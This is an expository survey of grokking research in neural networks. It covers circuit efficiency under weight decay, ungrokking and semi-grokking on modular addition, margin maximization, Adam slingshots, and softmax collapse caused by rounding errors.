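A circuit's efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. Efficiency matters because, after the network has fitted its training data, cross-entropy still pushes the logits and therefore the weights to grow, while weight decay shrinks the weights. Training settles where these two effects balance.

In an example with invented numbers, two circuits fit the training data for addition modulo 113 equally well, each giving the right answer a logit of 10 and the other 112 answers a logit of 0. Cross-entropy is about 0.005 for both. The memorizing circuit needs a weight norm of 30 to produce these logits, and the generalizing circuit needs a norm of 20. With λ = 0.001, the weight decay penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² is 0.45 for the memorizing circuit and 0.20 for the generalizing one. Switching to the generalizing circuit therefore cuts the total loss by more than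 half without changing the predictions on the training data.

The two circuits also settle at different strengths. Suppose logits grow with the cube of the norm, as in a three-layer ReLU network without biases. At a logit of 10, weight decay outweighs the loss gradient for both circuits, so both shrink. If each is alone in its network, the memorizing circuit settles at a logit of about 8.1 and a norm of 28. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, so it settles at a larger logit, about 9.0, with a smaller norm of 19.

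### Three ingredients and two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues list three ingredients that together produce grokking:

- The network can form a generalizing circuit as well as a memorizing one.
- The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
- Training builds the generalizing circuit more slowly.

To check that these are sufficient, they simulated the process without a neural network, using two fixed lookup tables to represent the circuits. Both tables give the right answer on training inputs. On test inputs, the generalizing table gives the right answer and the memorizing table gives a wrong one. Gradient descent adjusts only the strength of each table, and the combined answer on test inputs is right when the generalizing table is stronger.

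Each table also has a norm, which stands for the weights a real circuit would need. At strength 1, the norm is 1 for the generalizing table and 2 for the memorizing table. To control the speed of learning, the simulation makes each strength the product of two numbers, so the gradient for each number is proportional to the other. One starts at 0 in both tables. The other starts at 1 for the memorizing table but at 0.005 for the generalizing table, whose strength therefore grows 40,000 times more slowly at first.

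The simulation groks, with the memorizing table fitting the training data first. The generalizing table starts to grow noticeably by about step 2,500, and the test loss falls as this table takes over. The generalizing table can still grow then because weight decay has stopped the memorizing logits from rising, so the training loss still has a small gradient.

Varma and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time. When they raised the generalizing table's norm from 1 to 4, making it less efficient than the memorizing table, it never grew and the test loss stayed high. When they started both tables at 1, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. The case without a generalizing table needs no simulation, because only that table gives right answers on test inputs.

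The total norm falls during the simulated transition only because the generalizing table is replacing a less efficient one. Liu and colleagues describe the reverse order, in which a falling norm forces the network to change its solution. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) raises the same question about real networks: did a smaller norm lead to the better solution, or did the better solution allow the norm to fall?

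### What the two settings decide in the simulation

Varma and colleagues also worked out which strengths give the lowest total loss. They assume that the tables produce identical logits on the training data and that a table's norm grows as its strength to the power 1/κ. In a ReLU network without biases, κ would be the number of layers. For κ below 2, every table keeps some strength, in proportion to

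P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)),

where P is the table's norm at strength 1. The simulation used κ = 1.2, so the exponent is −3. The memorizing table has twice the norm and ends up with an eighth of the generalizing table's strength.

Stronger decay lowers both strengths but leaves their ratio at 8 to 1, because the formula does not contain λ. In this model, any positive λ therefore leads to the same final mixture, and the starting values affect only how long the change takes. At λ = 0 the argument favors neither table, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) objects that real networks can generalize without decay and with a growing norm.

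For κ of 2 or more, the loss is lowest when the most efficient table has all the strength, but gradient descent may not reach that solution. When κ is above 2, the penalty rises most steeply near zero strength, so a weak generalizing table would shrink back to zero. A simulation that memorized first could stay that way, and the final solution would then depend on the starting values too. Networks with three or more layers correspond to this case, so the simulation shows that the ingredients can produce grokking but not that they always do. Varma and colleagues present the simulation as a check on the idea, not as a model of real training runs.

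### Measuring efficiency on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues argue that which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorizing circuit needs additional weight norm to store each new example, while the generalizing circuit already gives the right answer and doesn't have to change. With enough data, memorizing should become less efficient than generalizing. The critical dataset size is the point where the two are equally efficient.

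To test this, they trained one-layer transformers with only one kind of circuit. For memorizing circuits, they used random training labels, which leave no rule to find. For generalizing circuits, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept networks in which the waves cos(ω(a + b − c)) accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. They varied weight decay, dataset size and random seed, and recorded the weight norm and the logit of the right answer.

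The results matched the prediction. Memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit when they had more examples to store. Generalizing networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size, although the method covers only sizes large enough for the network to generalize.

However, networks trained from different random seeds varied widely. Among the generalizing networks, Varma and colleagues saw a larger norm go with a larger logit only when they compared runs with the same seed and the same amount of data. The memorizing networks varied even more, and some were more efficient than some generalizing networks. The claim that the generalizing circuit is more efficient therefore describes typical circuits at a given dataset size and can be false for a particular pair.

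Varma and colleagues suspect that the seed determines which frequencies a network uses, and that some sets are more efficient than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* makes this plausible by comparing two-layer networks with the same number of neurons but different sets of frequencies. The gap between the right answer's logit and the others was largest when the network used every frequency and the waves' starting points were spread evenly around the circle.

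Varma and colleagues also tracked both circuits through one ordinary training run. They counted the part of the logits made of these waves as generalizing and the rest as memorizing. The network had fitted its training data by step 200, when its norm was highest. From then until step 1,500, both parts of the right answer's logit grew while the norm fell, so both circuits were becoming more efficient. The generalizing part overtook the memorizing part during this period, but the test loss started to fall only at about step 3,500. The crossover probably came later than it appears, because both circuits favor the right answer on training examples and the method counts some of the memorizing circuit's output as generalizing.

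### Why waves are efficient

These measurements show that the generalizing circuit's norm does not grow with the data, but they don't explain why a circuit made of waves needs so little norm. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a proof about the network that has the largest margin at a fixed norm. That network is the most efficient one possible if we measure efficiency by the margin instead of a single logit.

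Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input. Each neuron has three lists of weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. Each list can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They show that a neuron's average contribution to the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is a sum with one term per frequency. Each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in the three lists.

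Because of this product, a neuron contributes more when all its norm is in one frequency. With strength 1 in each list, its contribution is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the same norm is divided equally between two frequencies, each strength drops to 1/√2, and the contribution is 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71. A maximum-margin network therefore has only one frequency per neuron.

The theorem requires every frequency to appear somewhere in the network. The margin depends on the wrong answer whose score is closest to the right answer's, and with only a few frequencies, some wrong answers score close to the right one. When all (p − 1)/2 frequencies have equal strength, the cosines add up to (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong answer, so all the wrong answers are equally far below the right one.

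Morwani and colleagues construct a solution that fits the whole addition table without this structure, but its margin is smaller. They also cite a theorem by Wei and colleagues that the weights with the lowest total loss approach the maximum margin as weight decay goes to zero. As in the simulation, arbitrarily weak decay is therefore enough to select the maximum-margin solution, provided training finds the lowest total loss.

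The theorem covers a different situation from grokking. It treats the full table as training data, so it doesn't compare a generalizing circuit with one that memorizes a 30% sample. It also uses a different norm, which sums the cubes of the neurons' weight norms instead of their squares. For p = 113 it requires all 56 frequencies, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. In experiments with ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, most neurons used nearly, but not exactly, a single frequency. The theorem is strong evidence that waves are an efficient way to add, but weaker evidence about which circuit a transformer will learn.

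### A few neurons take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed one part of a network replacing another on a different task. Each input was a list of 40 values of 1 or −1, and the label was the product of three of them. The network had to learn from 1,000 examples which three values determined the label. It had 1,000 hidden neurons and was trained with a weight decay of 0.01.

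After the network grokked, six neurons were enough to reproduce its predictions in three of the runs, and eight were enough in the other two. Before that, it took orders of magnitude more. The weights of those six or eight neurons began to grow rapidly shortly before the network grokked, while the weights of most others decayed toward zero.

This is the reallocation that Varma and colleagues describe, but Merrill and colleagues did not measure how large a logit each group produced for its norm. The final circuit's small size is not evidence of efficiency either. Merrill and colleagues show that four neurons can solve the task, but none of their networks found that solution. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager and Vilimelis Aceituno (2026) changed the learning rule so that every neuron received an equally strong training signal. The share of neurons in the generalizing circuit rose from 60%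 to 99%, with similar accuracy on training and test data.

A similar selection occurs inside single neurons. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* reports a run on addition modulo 23 in which each neuron's main frequency kept growing after memorization while weight decay removed its other frequencies. Test loss dropped sharply during this stage, even though the total weight norm was still rising. The total norm can hide a shift from one circuit to another because it combines weights that are growing with weights that are shrinking.

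Merrill and colleagues also found that the early solution is "not exactly memorizing". They trained a transformer on addition, and before it grokked, its test accuracy matched the share of unseen pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. The efficiency measurements used random labels, which rule out this shortcut, so they probably overstate the norm needed to memorize addition. The effect should be modest, because when 30% of the table is training data, storing one answer for both orders of a pair reduces the number of stored answers by about 15%.

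### Why is the generalizing circuit slow?

Efficiency explains why a network would end up with the generalizing circuit, but not why it doesn't learn that circuit first. In the simulation, the generalizing table is slow because Varma and colleagues gave it a small starting value. They accept that large initial weights could cause the slowness in tasks such as image classification, where Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the weights to get grokking. They expect a different cause in arithmetic, but leave open what it is.

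Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the two speeds separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime, using half the table and λ = 1. They defined the generalizing time as the number of passes through the training data needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen pairs, and the memorizing time as the number needed to fit an equally large set of random labels.

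Larger models memorized and generalized faster, but the memorizing time fell more steeply with size. The memorizing time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's storage capacity that the random labels would fill, and was roughly 12e^(11.1f) passes. Memorizing takes about 3,100 passes if the labels would fill half the capacity, and about 37 if they would fill a tenth. The generalizing time fell only slightly faster than in inverse proportion to model size.

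Small models therefore generalized first and showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the training data. This result corresponds to the simulation without slow generalizing. Grokking began near the model size at which memorizing and generalizing take equally long. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking began at sizes about 32% below the prediction. The delay appears when memorizing becomes faster than generalizing, so the generalizing circuit need not be slow in absolute terms.

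This evidence has two limitations. Song and Ye count any delay that appears in all ten runs as grokking, and the shortest delays near the crossing were only a few passes. The generalizing time and the delay also come from the same accuracy curves, so the high correlation is not a fully independent test.

The study provides little evidence about the effects of weight decay and initialization scale. When Song and Ye varied weight decay from 0 to 3, they could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in 19 of 42 cases, and grokking typically began at little more than a third of the predicted size. When they halved or doubled the initial weights, they could locate both in only 5 of 15 cases, too few to show whether initialization scale matters.

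Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, trace the slowness to the layers before the output layer, which turn each input into an internal representation. On modular addition, permutations and the three-value product task, the output layer quickly adapted to the training examples, while the representation improved slowly from the start. Like Singh and colleagues, they conclude that feature learning is gradual and doesn't begin only after a lazy period. But they don't explain why good representations take so long to form.

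If the delay is the time needed to form the right representation, supplying part of that representation should shorten it. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained a transformer on addition modulo 97 with an extra loss term that rewards similar representations for chosen groups of examples. All ten runs without the extra term generalized. With it, 22 of 30 runs generalized within 50,000 steps when the groups contained pairs with the same sum, and 14 of 15 did when they contained pairs with the same difference, which requires the same waves in a different combination. None of the 20 runs with random groups generalized.

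Howe concludes that the delay is the time needed to form the right representation, but the extra term had a mixed effect on speed. The fastest run generalized after 2,000 steps, compared with 5,500 from the same starting weights without the term. At the strongest setting, only six of ten runs were faster than their counterparts, and at the two weaker settings the typical run was slower. The failure with random groups is also weak evidence, because the random-group term directly rewards memorizing and would hinder generalization whatever causes the delay.

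## Can a network that has generalized go back to memorizing?

Weight decay favors the circuit that produces its logits with the smaller weight norm, and with only a few training examples, that should be the memorizing circuit. A network that has grokked should therefore return to memorizing if training continues without most of the original data. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, before they tested it, and their networks did lose their ability to generalize.

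### Where the two efficiencies cross

Varma and colleagues derive the critical dataset size by considering how one extra training example affects a network's efficiency. They compare two networks trained with weight decay, one on D examples and the other on the same examples plus one more. On average, the second network can't be more efficient than the first. If it were, it would fit the original D examples just as well with a smaller norm, and training on those examples alone should have found it.

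If the network already predicts a new training example correctly, adding that example hardly changes the loss, and the same weights remain a good solution. Otherwise, the network needs a larger weight norm to fit it. So as the dataset grows, the required norm increases only for the memorizing circuit.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, the memorizing circuit had a norm of 30 and the generalizing circuit a norm of 20. If the norm of 30 is for 3,000 examples, and the squared norm grows in proportion to their number, then memorizing adds 0.3 to the squared norm per example. The generalizing circuit's squared norm is 400 regardless of the number of examples. The two are equal at about 1,330 examples, which is the critical dataset size. A task with few possible inputs may never reach this point, because even memorizing the complete table can require a smaller norm than generalizing.

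Memorizing has the smaller weight decay penalty at 1,000 examples, however strong the weight decay is. The penalty is λ/2 times the squared norm, which comes to 150λ for memorizing and 200λ for generalizing. Doubling λ doubles the difference, which should speed up the change from the generalizing circuit to the memorizing one.

This reasoning assumes that the norms of both circuits grow with their logits at the same rate. Weight decay affects how large the logits become, so if one circuit's norm grew faster than the other's, the critical size would change with λ. It is therefore worth testing whether the critical size stays the same as λ varies.

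### Taking data away from a network that has grokked

Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 cells of the addition table modulo 113, then continued training on a small part of it. In one set of runs, they used subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 cells (3% to 12% of the table), with ten random seeds for each size. Training accuracy stayed at 100%. Accuracy on the remaining cells collapsed with the smallest subsets and settled at intermediate values with medium-sized ones.

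They then repeated the experiment with different strengths of weight decay (λ). Final test accuracy dropped sharply from high to near zero as the subset got smaller, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. In these runs, the amount of data, rather than the strength of the decay, determined whether the network ended up generalizing.

The result is strong evidence that training moves toward solutions with a small norm, but it is less specific to circuits than it may seem. In Lyu and colleagues' theorem, the late solution fits the data with the smallest possible weights, and it does not depend on λ either. Any account in which weight decay selects such a solution would predict overlapping curves.

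Nine other tasks, taken from the modular arithmetic and permutation problems of Power and colleagues, gave broadly similar results. Each network trained for another 100,000 steps on its reduced dataset. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero. The threshold was independent of λ for most of the tasks. The fixed number of steps might explain some of the exceptions, since networks with weaker weight decay need longer to change.

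Ungrokking resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *When Data Falls Short* reports an ordinary case of such forgetting, in which a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 quickly lost that ability when it was trained on addition modulo 107. The new examples contradicted the old rule, so the network had to change.

Ungrokking involves no new examples, and the generalizing circuit still answers every remaining cell correctly. The network abandons the rule only because memorizing the few cells left takes smaller weights than computing the rule. Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting for which they can also predict a sharp threshold and a final accuracy that does not depend on λ.

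### Generalizing halfway

When the two circuits are about equally efficient, the theory allows either one circuit to take over completely or the network to keep a mixture of both. The ungrokking runs suggest a mixture, because the wave-based part of the right answer's logit rose steadily relative to the rest as the subset grew. That ratio changed by six orders of magnitude across the runs.

A new network trained near the critical size should then fit its training data and, after a delay, rise to middling test accuracy. This is called semi-grokking. It is hard to observe because the time to generalize grows extremely fast as the dataset shrinks, and the efficiency of the circuits varies from seed to seed. Varma and colleagues therefore used slightly more data than their estimate of the critical size. They hoped that some networks would form an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or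 an unusually efficient memorizing one, so that the two would be equally efficient.

The experiment covered 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12% to 16% of the table, with ten networks trained at each size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking. In one example, test accuracy settled at 83% after several temporary spikes.

Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for a while and then improved. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million steps and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that such a network finds a series of generalizing circuits, each more efficient than the last but slower to learn.

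They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training. So the six clear cases don't show that middling accuracy is a final state, since it could be a very long pause. The ungrokking runs are better evidence for stable mixtures, since networks that start from a generalizing solution settle much sooner.

### Why the threshold depends on the start

Varma and colleagues saw about 70% test accuracy at around 2,000 examples in a network trained from scratch, but at only 800 to 1,000 examples in networks that had first learned the full table. This is evidence against a single critical dataset size, which should produce middling accuracy at the same amount of data whether a network starts from random weights or from a solution that already generalizes.

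A likely reason is that the two kinds of network have different generalizing circuits. A network trained on the full table learns an efficient circuit and only has to keep it when the data shrink. A new network has to learn a circuit from far fewer examples and may end up with a less efficient one, which needs more data before it is more efficient than memorizing. With the invented numbers from before, raising the generalizing circuit's norm from 20 to 24.5 would raise the critical size from 1,330 examples to 2,000.

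The final training losses also support this explanation. In every case Varma and colleagues checked, the network that started from a generalizing solution ended with a lower training loss than one that started from random weights. The randomly initialized networks had therefore not found the best available solution.

The twofold gap is only a rough estimate. None of the new networks in the semi-grokking experiment trained on fewer than 1,500 examples, so the experiment could not have detected a lower threshold. The network that reached 70% was also unusual, because others in the same range generalized fully, including the one trained on 1,532 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

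The learning rate can have a similar effect. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) describes networks trained with Adam on 3,225 examples of addition modulo 127, which is 20% of the addition table. Training led to generalizing solutions made of waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but to memorizing solutions at 0.005. In the paper's theory, the data determine which kinds of solution are stable, and training then settles on one of them. With this amount of data, training could reach either kind.

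Network size also matters. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider networks needed less data to reach nearly perfect accuracy on unseen sums. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) also finds a threshold, though a much less sharp one, on Yelp reviews, where cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered performance by only about 5%. Both papers measure how well networks trained from scratch generalize, which depends on how easily training finds a solution as well as on which solution is more efficient.

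The amount of data determines whether a given memorizing circuit needs a smaller weight norm than a given generalizing one to produce the same outputs. Weight decay pushes the network toward the circuit with the smaller norm, and its strength mainly affects how fast this happens. The starting weights affect which circuits the network finds. Varma and colleagues compared random starting weights with trained ones but did not vary the initialization scale α, so their results don't show whether larger random weights would raise the threshold.

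### Learning from a network that has grokked

*When Data Falls Short* seems to challenge the idea of a critical size, because its networks generalized from less data than the paper considers sufficient. They did so through distillation, in which a student network learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher network.

The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 after training on 35% of the table. The student was trained on addition modulo 107, so it could not copy the teacher's answers. Its training loss combined the usual error on the labels with a measure of how far its probabilities were from the teacher's. The probabilities were compared at the point in the input where a network has read both numbers and the operation but not yet the modulus. This was meant to pass on a general representation of addition.

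With 20% of the table, or about 2,290 examples, students trained without a teacher did not generalize within 30,000 steps, either with Adam and no weight decay or with AdamW at λ = 1. Students with a teacher generalized quickly in both cases, though weight decay improved their final accuracy. A larger network that had to learn both tasks also failed to generalize from labels alone when either task had too little data. It did generalize, though not perfectly, with as little as 25% of the second table when it was trained only to match two smaller networks that had grokked.

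This is compatible with the efficiency account, because the paper uses "critical" in a different sense. It puts the threshold at about 25% of the table because networks with less data did not grok in the available time. Varma and colleagues mean the dataset size at which the memorizing and generalizing circuits are equally efficient, which they place at roughly 6% to 8% based on their ungrokking runs. At 20%, the generalizing circuit is probably already more efficient, and the teacher helps the student find it sooner.

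Other experiments confirm that networks can generalize from less than 25% of the table. The transformers in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* grokked with 20%, but only after an average delay of about 50,000 steps, well past a 30,000-step limit. Varma and colleagues' network that generalized from 12% of its table took 18 million steps.

A teacher could also lower the true critical size. A student that memorizes has to store a list of probabilities for each example instead of one answer, which should require a larger norm, while a generalizing student could produce much of that list from the same rule. Testing this would require training a student on less than about 6% of the table, well below the 20% used here.

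In the paper, a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 learned addition modulo 107 without the usual delay when trained on it directly, so a network's learning can be passed on without distillation. This agrees with the ungrokking results, where a network that already had a good circuit also needed less data.

The paper also uses these students to object that networks can generalize without weight decay while their norm grows. But the paper tracks only the norm, and a rising norm is compatible with a more efficient circuit if the logits grow too.

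### Losing generalization on the same data

A network can also stop generalizing without any change to its training data. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, repeated the MNIST experiment in which Liu and colleagues had induced grokking with large starting weights. They used α = 8, no weight decay and 10 million training steps. The network fitted its training data within about 100,000 steps, and its test accuracy peaked after about a million. Test accuracy then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the weight norm kept growing. Prakash and Martin call this late decline anti-grokking.

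Prakash and Martin's *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also tests a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% after grokking to 68% in the late stage. Both networks kept much of what they had learned, although the paper describes the collapse in both tasks as a return to chance. Chance would be 10% for the digits and under 1% for addition.

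Weight decay drives the network back to memorizing in ungrokking but protects generalization in anti-grokking. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, the MNIST network lost only a little accuracy after its peak and then stayed level. The efficiency account depends on weight decay, so it does not predict a collapse in a network trained without weight decay. Misgrokking, like anti-grokking, happens on unchanged data, but in misgrokking weight decay moves the network to the worse solution.

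A collapse is still possible when weight decay is very weak. In Prakash and Martin's *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), a small transformer modeled on GPT-2 learned to combine pairs of facts, then lost much of this ability late in training. The run used λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0001, so decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 14% over its 1.5 million steps. In the MNIST run with λ = 0.01, decay alone would shrink the weights by a factor of e every 200,000 steps, so it had ample time to take effect.

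To find out what changes inside the network, Prakash and Martin shuffled the entries of each layer's weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any learned arrangement, so the result should look like a random matrix. But if a few weights are extremely large, the shuffled matrix still has some eigenvalues far outside the range expected by chance. They call these outliers correlation traps. On MNIST, they found none before the collapse. By the end, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps without weight decay and 2 with it.

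The MNIST network had also come to rely less on the shapes of the digits. It almost always classified random noise as a 5 when the noise had the same average brightness and contrast as the images. Replacing the direction of one trap in the first layer with a random direction weakened this bias. But removing most traps either lowered test accuracy further or hardly affected it, so there is better evidence that the traps are a sign of the collapse than that they cause it.

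On modular addition, the same three frequencies were the strongest before, during and after the period of good generalization. In the late stage, the logits averaged over all pairs still peaked at the right answer. But by then these frequencies accounted for only about 12% of the squared size of the embeddings, down from 89% when the network generalized well. This looks more like the generalizing circuit still working but being overwhelmed by other growing weights than like a new circuit replacing it.

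Prakash and Martin do not establish why those weights grow. Their MNIST and GPT-2 runs both used AdamW, which can turn very small gradients into steps of ordinary size. Without much weight decay, the weights could keep growing if these steps add up after the network has fitted its data. Repeating the long runs with plain gradient descent would show whether AdamW is responsible.

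## Can a network grok without weight decay?

Networks can grok without weight decay. Power and colleagues' network grokked division after close to a million steps, and Kumar and colleagues' two-layer network grokked while its weight norm rose. Something other than decay must have moved these networks away from their early solutions, and researchers have proposed several candidates. They have also found that ordinary rounding errors can stop a network from generalizing when nothing limits its weights.

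### Margins that grow by themselves

Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a network that classifies all its training examples correctly still has a gradient. For one example, let m be the gap between the right answer's logit and the logarithm of the other logits' summed exponentials. The loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), or about e^(−m) when m is large, so examples with small gaps dominate the gradient.

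This effect gets stronger as the weights grow. If two examples have gaps of 5 and 6, the first contributes about 2.7 times as much to the loss. If a linear classifier's weights grow tenfold, the gaps become 50 and 60, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. The hardest examples then almost entirely determine how training changes the direction of the weights, which increases the margin relative to the norm.

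Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that gradient descent on homogeneous networks approaches first-order points of the maximum-margin problem even without weight decay. Their own theorem shows that training with weak decay also approaches such points late in training. In theory, a classifier can reach this kind of solution without decay, but it needs far more time. For linear classifiers, the gap to the best margin shrinks roughly as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving the gap means squaring the training time, for example from a million steps to a trillion.

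To see the whole process, Lyu and colleagues repeated their run on addition modulo 97 without weight decay (λ = 0) and divided the learning rate by the current loss. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the sum of all learning rates so far, so each step multiplies t by a roughly constant factor. The network fitted its training data early, and its test accuracy then rose gradually from about 0% to 100% as t went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. At the original learning rate of 0.002, it would take more than 10^102 steps to reach even the start of this rise, whereas with weight decay test accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps.

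Lyu and colleagues also mention a proof by Zhiwei Xu, Yutong Wang and others that two-layer networks can grok on XOR cluster data with noisy labels. The points in such data form four clusters, and opposite clusters share a label, so no straight line separates the two classes. Boursier and colleagues count this result among the examples of grokking without weight decay. The proof doesn't show whether test accuracy rises suddenly or gradually.

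With plain gradient descent, margin maximization is much too slow to explain grokking within a million steps. Adam may speed it up because its rescaled steps, much like those in the run by Lyu and colleagues, need not shrink with the loss.

### Slingshots

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) connected grokking without weight decay to a repeating instability in Adam and similar optimizers. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division. It fitted its training data by about step 300, but accuracy on unseen pairs began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

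After the network had fitted its data, the norm of its output layer went through cycles that Thilak and colleagues called slingshots. In each cycle, the norm grew rapidly while the training loss stayed low and the internal features hardly changed. Then the loss spiked, the features changed quickly and the norm leveled off. Accuracy on unseen pairs typically improved at these transitions. Thilak and colleagues concluded that grokking without explicit regularization happens almost exclusively when slingshots begin.

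Their main evidence comes from varying Adam's ε, a small constant that Adam adds to its measure of gradient size before dividing by it. The networks that grokked were exactly those that had slingshots. With the largest value, ε = 10⁻⁵, the network did not generalize within 500,000 steps.

But a larger ε also slows late training in general. When a weight's gradient has shrunk to 10⁻⁸, Adam moves the weight by about half the learning rate if ε is 10⁻⁸, but by only about a thousandth of it if ε is 10⁻⁵. The networks without slingshots may simply have needed more time.

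Several later cases of grokking had no slingshots. Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent, and Thilak and colleagues never saw slingshots with that method. Lyu and colleagues also used plain gradient descent and kept the learning rate low enough to rule out instability. Slingshots are therefore not necessary for grokking, though they might still help some networks trained with Adam.

### When rounding stops learning

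Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so adding a number below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. The usual way of computing cross-entropy includes the sum 1 + e^(−m), which rounds to 1 once the gap m exceeds about 16.6. The loss and the gradient for the right answer's logit then become exactly zero. The gradients for the wrong answers stay nonzero because the computer never adds them to 1.

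Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse, after the function that turns logits into probabilities. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on 40% of the addition table, test accuracy never improved. With more data, it rose until collapse set in. Generalization stopped later in 64-bit arithmetic and earlier in 16-bit. Setting the gradients for the correct answers to zero by hand had much the same effect as collapse.

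The logits get this large because a network that has fitted its data can lower cross-entropy by scaling up all its logits by the same factor, without changing its predictions. In a homogeneous network, scaling up the weights without changing their direction does this. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted its data, updates aligned strongly with this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. Weight decay opposes this growth by shrinking the weights along the same line.

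Large starting weights make the problem worse. In the MNIST experiment with enlarged starting weights, cross-entropy loss and no weight decay, collapse stopped the network from learning further. A large initialization can therefore determine whether a network generalizes, for a reason unrelated to the solutions available to it.

Prieto and colleagues tried two remedies. One, StableMax, replaces the exponential e^x in the softmax with x + 1 for x ≥ 0 and with 1/(1 − x) for x < 0. With two possible answers, logits of 8.3 and −8.3 are enough to cause collapse under the usual softmax, while StableMax would require about 4,100 and −4,100. Networks with StableMax grokked without weight decay on three tasks, including the addition task with 40% of the table, while their weight norms rose substantially.

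The other remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that only lengthens or shortens the weights:

w ← w − η(g − ((w·g)/(w·w)) w)

Networks trained this way generalized without the initial period of overfitting, in one case reaching 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. When this method uses plain gradient descent, each step is at right angles to the weights and can't reduce their norm, so a falling norm can't explain this result.

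These remedies change more than the rounding, since StableMax is a different loss function and ⊥Grad changes the path of training. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) provides a cleaner test by rewriting the computation so that e^(−m) is no longer lost to rounding, while keeping the loss mathematically the same. On the task a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, a network with the standard computation reached 61% test accuracy by about step 1,250 and then fell to 23%. With the corrected computation, it kept improving to 85%. Rounding clearly stopped this network from improving, but the result leaves open whether it would have generalized fully.

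Rounding errors may not explain every failure to grok without weight decay. Barron and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues had already used 64-bit precision to reduce these errors. At that precision, collapse requires a logit gap of about 36.7. If Nanda and colleagues also used it in their runs without weight decay, those networks may have failed to grok because training was too short.

### How rounding produces slingshots

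Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced slingshots to the same rounding error. Computing only the loss in 64-bit precision made the spikes disappear, even though the network's weights stayed in 32-bit. They explain the cycle as follows:

1. After collapse, the gradients for an example's logits no longer add up to zero, because the right answer's share is missing. The average of the output weights drifts in one direction and the average of the features drifts in the opposite one. Each drift accelerates the other.
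2. The remaining gradients are tiny, around 3 × 10⁻⁹ in their example, so Adam's running measure of gradient size shrinks too.
3. The drift eventually pushes some examples back below the collapse threshold. The right answer's gradient suddenly returns, at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ or more.
4. Adam's average gradient rises to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and its measure of gradient size to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. With η = 0.001 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the step is 0.001 × 1.5/(2.7 + 1), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴. Earlier steps were around 10⁻⁵. The large step makes the predictions nearly random, and the loss spikes.

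This would also explain why Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots with Adagrad, an optimizer whose measure of gradient size never shrinks.

It is less clear whether the spikes help a network generalize. In modular division, Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy rise with each spike and reach 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that the disturbance helps the network find a better solution. But a spike also caused the fall from 61% to 23% in Barron and colleagues' experiment.

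Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to layer normalization, which rescales a network's activations to a standard size. When layer normalization comes just before the output layer, enlarging the earlier weights doesn't change the logits, but it makes each later update smaller relative to those weights. A spike that enlarges them therefore acts like a cut in the learning rate. With neither layer normalization nor weight decay, the spike is only harmful.

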